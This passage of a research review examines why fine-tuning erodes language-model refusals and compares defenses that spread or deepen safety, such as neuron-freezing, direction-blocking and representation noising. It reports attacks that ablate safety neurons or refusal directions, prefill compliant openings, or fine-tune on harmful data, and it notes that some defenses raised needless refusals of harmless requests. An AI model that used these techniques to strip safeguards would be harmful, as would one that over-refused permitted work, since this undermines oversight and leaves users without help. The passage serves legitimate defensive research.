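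The damage that Springer and colleagues call inevitable follows only where all three conditions hold. They confirmed that sensitivity was concentrated in a few directions in the models they examined. The second derivatives needed to measure how the gradient turned would have taken too much computation, so they instead calculated how far finished updates overlapped with the sensitive directions. After full fine-tuning of two small Llama and Qwen models, the overlap mostly separated harmful datasets from benign ones, though it missed one subset of Alpaca that did a lot of damage. With LoRA, it showed no clear relation to harmfulness. An overlap at the end of training could also have been there from the first step, so it doesn't show that curvature caused it. And not every model got worse. With LoRA, Llama-3.2-3B scored 1.10 for harmfulness after training on dialogue summaries or school mathematics,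 compared with 1.11 before.

Measurements taken during training give mixed support to Springer and colleagues' theory. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* tracked Qwen3-8B as it trained on Dolly. The model's safety score fell only from 5 to 4 while the weights moved rapidly early in training, then dropped below 1 after the movement had slowed. This looks like the delayed failure expected from a fourth-power law. But from the start, the weights moved in the direction that harmful fine-tuning would have taken them, which is less consistent with the idea that training initially misses the sensitive directions. That direction isn't necessarily one of the sensitive ones, though, and part of it may reflect what any training on example answers does to a model.

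Qi and colleagues found much faster damage. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, attack success reached 22.1% after ten steps of training on dialogue summaries and only 25.5% after more than 600. They suspect the cause is how ordinary answers begin. The aligned model is very likely to begin with a stock phrase such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", whereas the task data go straight to the answer. Training on these data therefore produces large gradients at the first tokens, which may also disturb the openings of refusals. This explanation doesn't require a gradual turn towards safety directions.

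### A refusal signal that survives

Guo and colleagues studied the internals of models that had lost their safety alignment after benign fine-tuning. They first gave Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B extra safety training, on either 256 or about 10,000 examples, until attack success was 0%. Full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples then raised it to between 60% and 86%. The Llama model trained on 256 extra safety examples had the highest rate, 85.7%. Guo and colleagues describe the loss of general ability as mild, which is fair for Qwen but less so for Llama. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing would score 25%, that same Llama model fell from 66% to 52%.

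They then tracked the scores of refusal and compliance words at each layer by converting its internal state into token scores, as if it were the last layer. In the damaged Llama model, the refusal score still rose in the later layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and higher. They concluded that fine-tuning leaves the model's ability to recognize harm largely intact and disrupts the "routing" that turns this recognition into a refusal.

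To find where the switch happens, they used activation patching, which copies internal states from the aligned model into the damaged one. Copying the state after the final layer restored 96.9% of the aligned model's preference for refusal words over compliance words at the first token. A high figure is expected here, because only a rescaling and the conversion into token scores come after that layer, so copying its state transfers nearly the whole decision. Copying earlier states restored less, which is more informative because it shows that the damaged model's later layers still turned a state from the aligned model towards compliance.

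Refusal was also easy to restore. Ten safety examples brought attack success back to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 benign examples, and 50 were enough after 5,000. The internal scores are better evidence that safety knowledge survives than the effect of a refusal opening, which Guo and colleagues also cite. A refusal opening also worked on the Llama-2 base model, which had no safety training to preserve, so its effect may reflect only that language models tend to continue a refusal once it has begun. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2026) reaches a conclusion similar to that of Guo and colleagues, finding that fine-tuned models keep the shape of their loss on harmful content.

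Guo and colleagues also measured sharpness, the largest sensitivity in the Fisher matrix. Sharpness is high if a tiny step in the most sensitive direction greatly changes the probability of a refusal. Before the extra safety training, the most sensitive direction accounted for 49% of the measured sensitivity for refusals, compared with 27% for science questions. This supports the idea that refusal depends on few directions.

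Safety training reduced sharpness about a hundredfold in most layers, which appears to conflict with Springer and colleagues' theory that aligned behavior lies in sharply curved directions. The two can be partly reconciled, because sensitivity can be concentrated in a few directions and still be low overall. But if sensitivity is low, small updates should do little damage, and a rapid collapse would need another explanation.

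Guo and colleagues' own explanation is that benign fine-tuning makes the final layers sharp again. In one part of the last layer, sharpness rose 11.2-fold for refusals and 1.2-fold for science questions. But the rise may result from the loss of refusals rather than cause it. They took the test requests from the safety training data and calculated sharpness from the gradients of chosen refusals, which shrink as the model becomes nearly certain of them. Training on such refusals would therefore lower measured sharpness almost automatically, and anything that made the refusals less probable would tend to raise it again.

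### Unusual examples and poor training settings

A few unusual examples in the benign data might cause most of the loss of safety. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) reports that small sets of selected outliers did more harm than larger selections that included more typical examples. In Springer and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning on 100 selected Alpaca examples raised Llama-3.2-3B's harmfulness score to 3.70, compared with 1.76 for 100 random ones.

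Outlier examples can't be the whole cause, though. Guo and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on the Alpaca examples that two methods ranked least dangerous. Attack success still reached 53% to 55% with one method and 62% to 71% with the other, compared with 63% to 83% for random examples. The choice of data affects how much damage fine-tuning does, but under these training settings even the examples ranked least dangerous broke refusal.

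Those settings may matter more than the examples. Kim and colleagues cut unsafe responses from 16% to about 5% by tuning the settings, and to 2.7% by keeping a running average of the weights during training. The averaging keeps the model closer to its aligned starting point and reduced usefulness only slightly. Staying close didn't seem to be enough on its own, since a standard penalty on moving away from the original weights left the rate at 14.4%. Better settings gave much less protection against adversarially worded requests, where the rate fell only from 57.5% to 48.9%.

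Qi and colleagues also tested an even simpler fix, which was to raise the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps. This cut attack success after training on dialogue summaries from 23.4% to 3.8%, with no loss of performance on the task. Adding their early-token constraint to the gradual start lowered attack success only slightly further on this dataset, to 3.2%. Large early steps therefore seem to cause much of the safety loss when Llama-2 is fine-tuned on benign data, and a provider can avoid them without knowing where refusal is located in the model.

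Harmful data are different. The same gradual start left attack success at 89.4% after training on harmful examples, compared with 88.9% without it.

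## Attempts to spread safety across more of the model

If refusal is fragile because it depends on few units, one remedy is to make it depend on more. Several methods published in 2026 try to do this by finding the units that refusal relies on, switching them off or holding them fixed, and training the model to refuse anyway, so that other units have to take over. The developer then releases the model with every unit working.

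### Addition by Subtraction

In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) compare a model's internal activity on harmful requests with its activity on closely matched harmless ones. They mark roughly the 5% of neurons in each layer whose activity differs most, freeze them, and set the most important fifth of them to zero before training begins. During training, they zero another fifth every 200 steps, until the model has to refuse without any of the marked neurons. At the end, they restore them all.

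The training data contain pairs of responses to the same request, one preferred (y₊) and one rejected (y₋). For harmful requests, the preferred response is the safer one. The loss for each pair is

−log σ(β [log p(y₊)/p₀(y₊) − log p(y₋)/p₀(y₋)]),

where p is a response's probability under the model in training, p₀ is its probability under a fixed reference copy, β is a constant, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model shifts probability from the rejected response to the preferred one. The team used 1,000 safety pairs, along with harmless requests to keep the model useful.

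To test the result, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko searched the trained models for safety neurons again and removed the ones they found. They also tried a second search method, and they removed a single "refusal direction", a pattern of internal activity that earlier research had linked to refusal. The table's removal columns give the average usefulness of the model's responses to 313 harmful requests, from 0 (a refusal or nothing useful) to 1. The last column gives the share of 100 harmless but alarming-sounding requests that the model refused.

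| Model | Neurons removed, same search | Neurons removed, second search | Refusal direction removed | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.71 → 0.23 | 0.50 → 0.05 | 0.80 → 0.08 | 2% → 4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.81 → 0.11 | 0.84 → 0.03 | 0.75 → 0.05 | 5% → 1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.74 → 0.33 | 0.79 → 0.37 | 0.57 → 0.30 | 4% → 4% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 0.79 → 0.13 | 0.89 → 0.44 | 0.70 → 0.09 | 3% → 1% |

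Removing three times as many neurons, about 15% of the total, raised the scores in the first removal column to only 0.25–0.39. The trained models also complied less often with harmful requests reworded to get past refusal. Across ten kinds of rewording, average attack success fell from 42–69% to 13–33%.

General ability suffered little. Scores on four tests of knowledge and reasoning changed by −3.7 to +3.0 percentage points, and scores on a test of truthfulness rose by 9 to 14 points. The figures for needless refusals are weaker evidence than they seem, because the training data included 150 other requests from the same benchmark.

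Dashtbani and Dmitrienko ran a control that the freezing experiments lacked, in which they switched off randomly chosen neurons. In Gemma, preference training alone lowered the score from 0.71 to 0.52, and switching off random neurons during training lowered it to 0.50. Switching off all the safety neurons at the start lowered it to 0.38, and switching them off gradually lowered it to 0.23. The choice of neurons therefore mattered, at least in this model. It is less certain that refusal is now widely spread, because the team inferred this from the models' resistance to removal and did not measure it directly.

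### Other methods

*SafeNeuron* (2026) freezes the safety neurons during preference training. In tests by two rival teams, this cut the success rate of neuron removal from 89% to 22% in a Llama model and from 89% to 58% in a Qwen model. Frozen neurons continue to work during training, so the model may have little need to build substitutes.

In *No Single Neuron of Failure*, Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026) instead use a method called Distributed Safety Alignment, which switches off the 8,000 neurons that contribute most to refusal. It also switches off a random 15% of the others at each training step, to keep refusal from settling in another small group. In Qwen2.5-7B, this cut the success rate of an attack that removes 3,700 neurons from 89% to 3%, while needless refusals rose only from 4.0% to 4.8%. Most of this gain may not have come from spreading refusal, however, because ordinary refusal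 training on the same data had already brought attack success down to 12% or less. Removing a single refusal direction also still worked on this model 92% of the time, compared with 96% before, so refusal can withstand the loss of thousands of neurons and still depend on one direction of internal activity. In Llama-3.2-3B, the success rate of removing that direction fell from 42% to 5%.

During fine-tuning for a task, *NeuronGuard* repeatedly identifies the model's current safety neurons and trains the model to refuse both with and without them. After Llama-3.1-8B was fine-tuned this way to classify the sentiment of sentences, attacks that removed its safety neurons succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 89% without the defense. Accuracy on the task was 92%, compared with 93% without the defense. Training the model to refuse without the safety neurons still left attack success at 78% until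 the team added a term to the training objective that keeps the model's predictions similar whether or not those neurons are on.

*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) proposes a training method that targets directions of internal activity instead of neurons. The method finds a direction that refusal depends on, blocks it, trains the model to refuse without it, and repeats this up to ten times while keeping all the earlier directions blocked. In Llama-3-8B, blocking all ten directions after training raised attack success only from 0% to 1%. When only the newest direction was blocked in each round of training, the same test raised attack success to 97%. Across five models, the method reduced the average success rate of six kinds of adversarial prompt from about 28% to 1.6%. Some models became noticeably more reluctant to answer harmless requests that sounded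 harmful. Gemma-2-9B answered all 50 such requests before the training and 76% of them afterwards.

### Surviving removal and surviving retraining

None of these four papers reports what happens when someone fine-tunes the finished model on harmful or benign data. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko exclude adversarial fine-tuning from the attacks they consider. Xie and colleagues tested removal, and Coalson and Hong tested removal and adversarial prompts. *NeuronGuard* applies its defense throughout benign fine-tuning, so it shows what a provider might achieve during training but not whether the result would survive later fine-tuning on another customer's data. Its mathematical guarantee also assumes that an attacker can disturb only the original safety neurons, whereas fine-tuning can change any trainable weight.

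Resistance to removal doesn't imply resistance to retraining, because removal deletes a limited set of units, while gradient descent can adjust every unit at once. Xie and colleagues analyze their method by treating the tendency to refuse as a sum of contributions from individual neurons:

r = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ.

Suppose that n neurons contribute equally to a total r, and that refusal disappears when r reaches zero. Removing 50 neurons halves r if there are 100 of them, but lowers it by only 0.5% if there are 10,000. Training, however, could lower every contribution a little. Each would have to fall by r/n, so the length of the combined change would be √n × r/n, or r/√n. With 100 times as many neurons, this length would be only a tenth as great. The calculation assumes that each contribution is equally easy to change however many there are, which may not be true in a real network. Still, it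 shows that spreading refusal across more neurons could make a model harder to damage by removing neurons without making it harder to retrain.

The case for spreading safety is stronger if the units act as backups, any one of which is enough to produce a refusal, because fine-tuning would then have to disable all of them. If ten backups used separate weights and disabling each took a weight change of the same length, disabling them all would take a change about 3.2 times as long (√10). That might be enough to protect a model from benign fine-tuning, which isn't directly aimed at disabling them, but harmful fine-tuning could continue for longer.

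Backup refusal signals would help much less if they all acted through the same later layers, because a change there could defeat many of them at once. Guo and colleagues found that after benign fine-tuning, the later layers could turn even an aligned model's internal state towards compliance.

The evidence that backups would slow retraining is indirect. Searching again after each removal, Xie and colleagues had to remove 8,004 neurons from their trained Qwen model to weaken refusal as much as removing 183 did in the original. This doesn't show how many training steps the model would withstand.

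Removing ten refusal directions hardly affected Coalson and Hong's trained Llama-3-8B, but the model still responded harmfully 84% to 88% of the time when they supplied the first 5 to 25 tokens of a compliant answer. The other models did better, and the average rate across all five fell from 50% to 22%. The Llama result shows that refusal can survive the loss of many directions and still depend on the first few tokens of the answer. Since harmful fine-tuning changes the opening tokens most, such a model could remain easy to retrain. Training a model to recover after a harmful opening addresses this weakness directly, but it gave only partial protection against harmful fine-tuning.

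### Representation noising

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) designed an older defense, *Representation Noising*, from the start to withstand retraining. They aimed to protect open weights by making harmful behavior slow to relearn. They counted a defense as successful if an attacker would need more training steps than their budget allowed. They also required that the model stay useful and remain trainable on harmless tasks, and that the protection extend to harmful examples not used in building it.

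They argued that ordinary safety training leaves the model's harmful knowledge in place and merely suppresses it, which would explain why fine-tuning recovers it so quickly. Their method tries to remove that knowledge by minimizing

L = L(harmless) + α L(noise) − β L(harmful).

The first term preserves the model's ordinary abilities. The second pushes its internal states on harmful text towards random noise, layer by layer, so that later layers have less information to rebuild a harmful answer from. The third makes harmful answers less probable. The constants α and β set the balance between the terms.

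Rosati and colleagues then fine-tuned defended and undefended versions of Llama-2-7b-Chat on harmful questions with compliant answers. The table shows the average score from a classifier that rates harmfulness from 0 to 1.

| Preparation before the attack | Before attack | 1,000 examples, low learning rate | 10,000 examples, low learning rate | 10,000 examples, high learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
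| None | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Extra refusal training | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| First and last terms only | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Representation noising | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

Extra refusal training on 10,000 harmful questions gave no protection. This is a reason to doubt methods that aim to strengthen refusal, although the training did not try to spread refusal across more of the model. Training without the noise term slowed the weakest attack but failed against stronger ones. Rosati and colleagues concluded that protection depends on "depth", meaning how thoroughly the method removes harmful information across all the layers.

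Depth in this sense is different from distributed safety. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes representation noising as a shift from maintaining safe outputs to eliminating the information that harmful tasks need. A model with many refusal mechanisms may still contain the information needed to comply, so fine-tuning only has to stop it from refusing. If representation noising works as intended, fine-tuning also has to restore that information. The results therefore support changing many layers, but they don't show that spreading refusal over those layers would have the same effect.

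The protection may also be narrower than the table suggests. Rosati and colleagues claim that it extends to kinds of harm left out of the defense training only if they come from the same distribution as the attacker's data. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Qi, Wei and colleagues reexamined representation noising and another defense of this type, and argued that tests of such safeguards can easily make them look more durable than they are. An attacker can choose the data and training settings after seeing the defense, so withstanding a fixed set of attacks is weak evidence that a defense would withstand a determined attacker.
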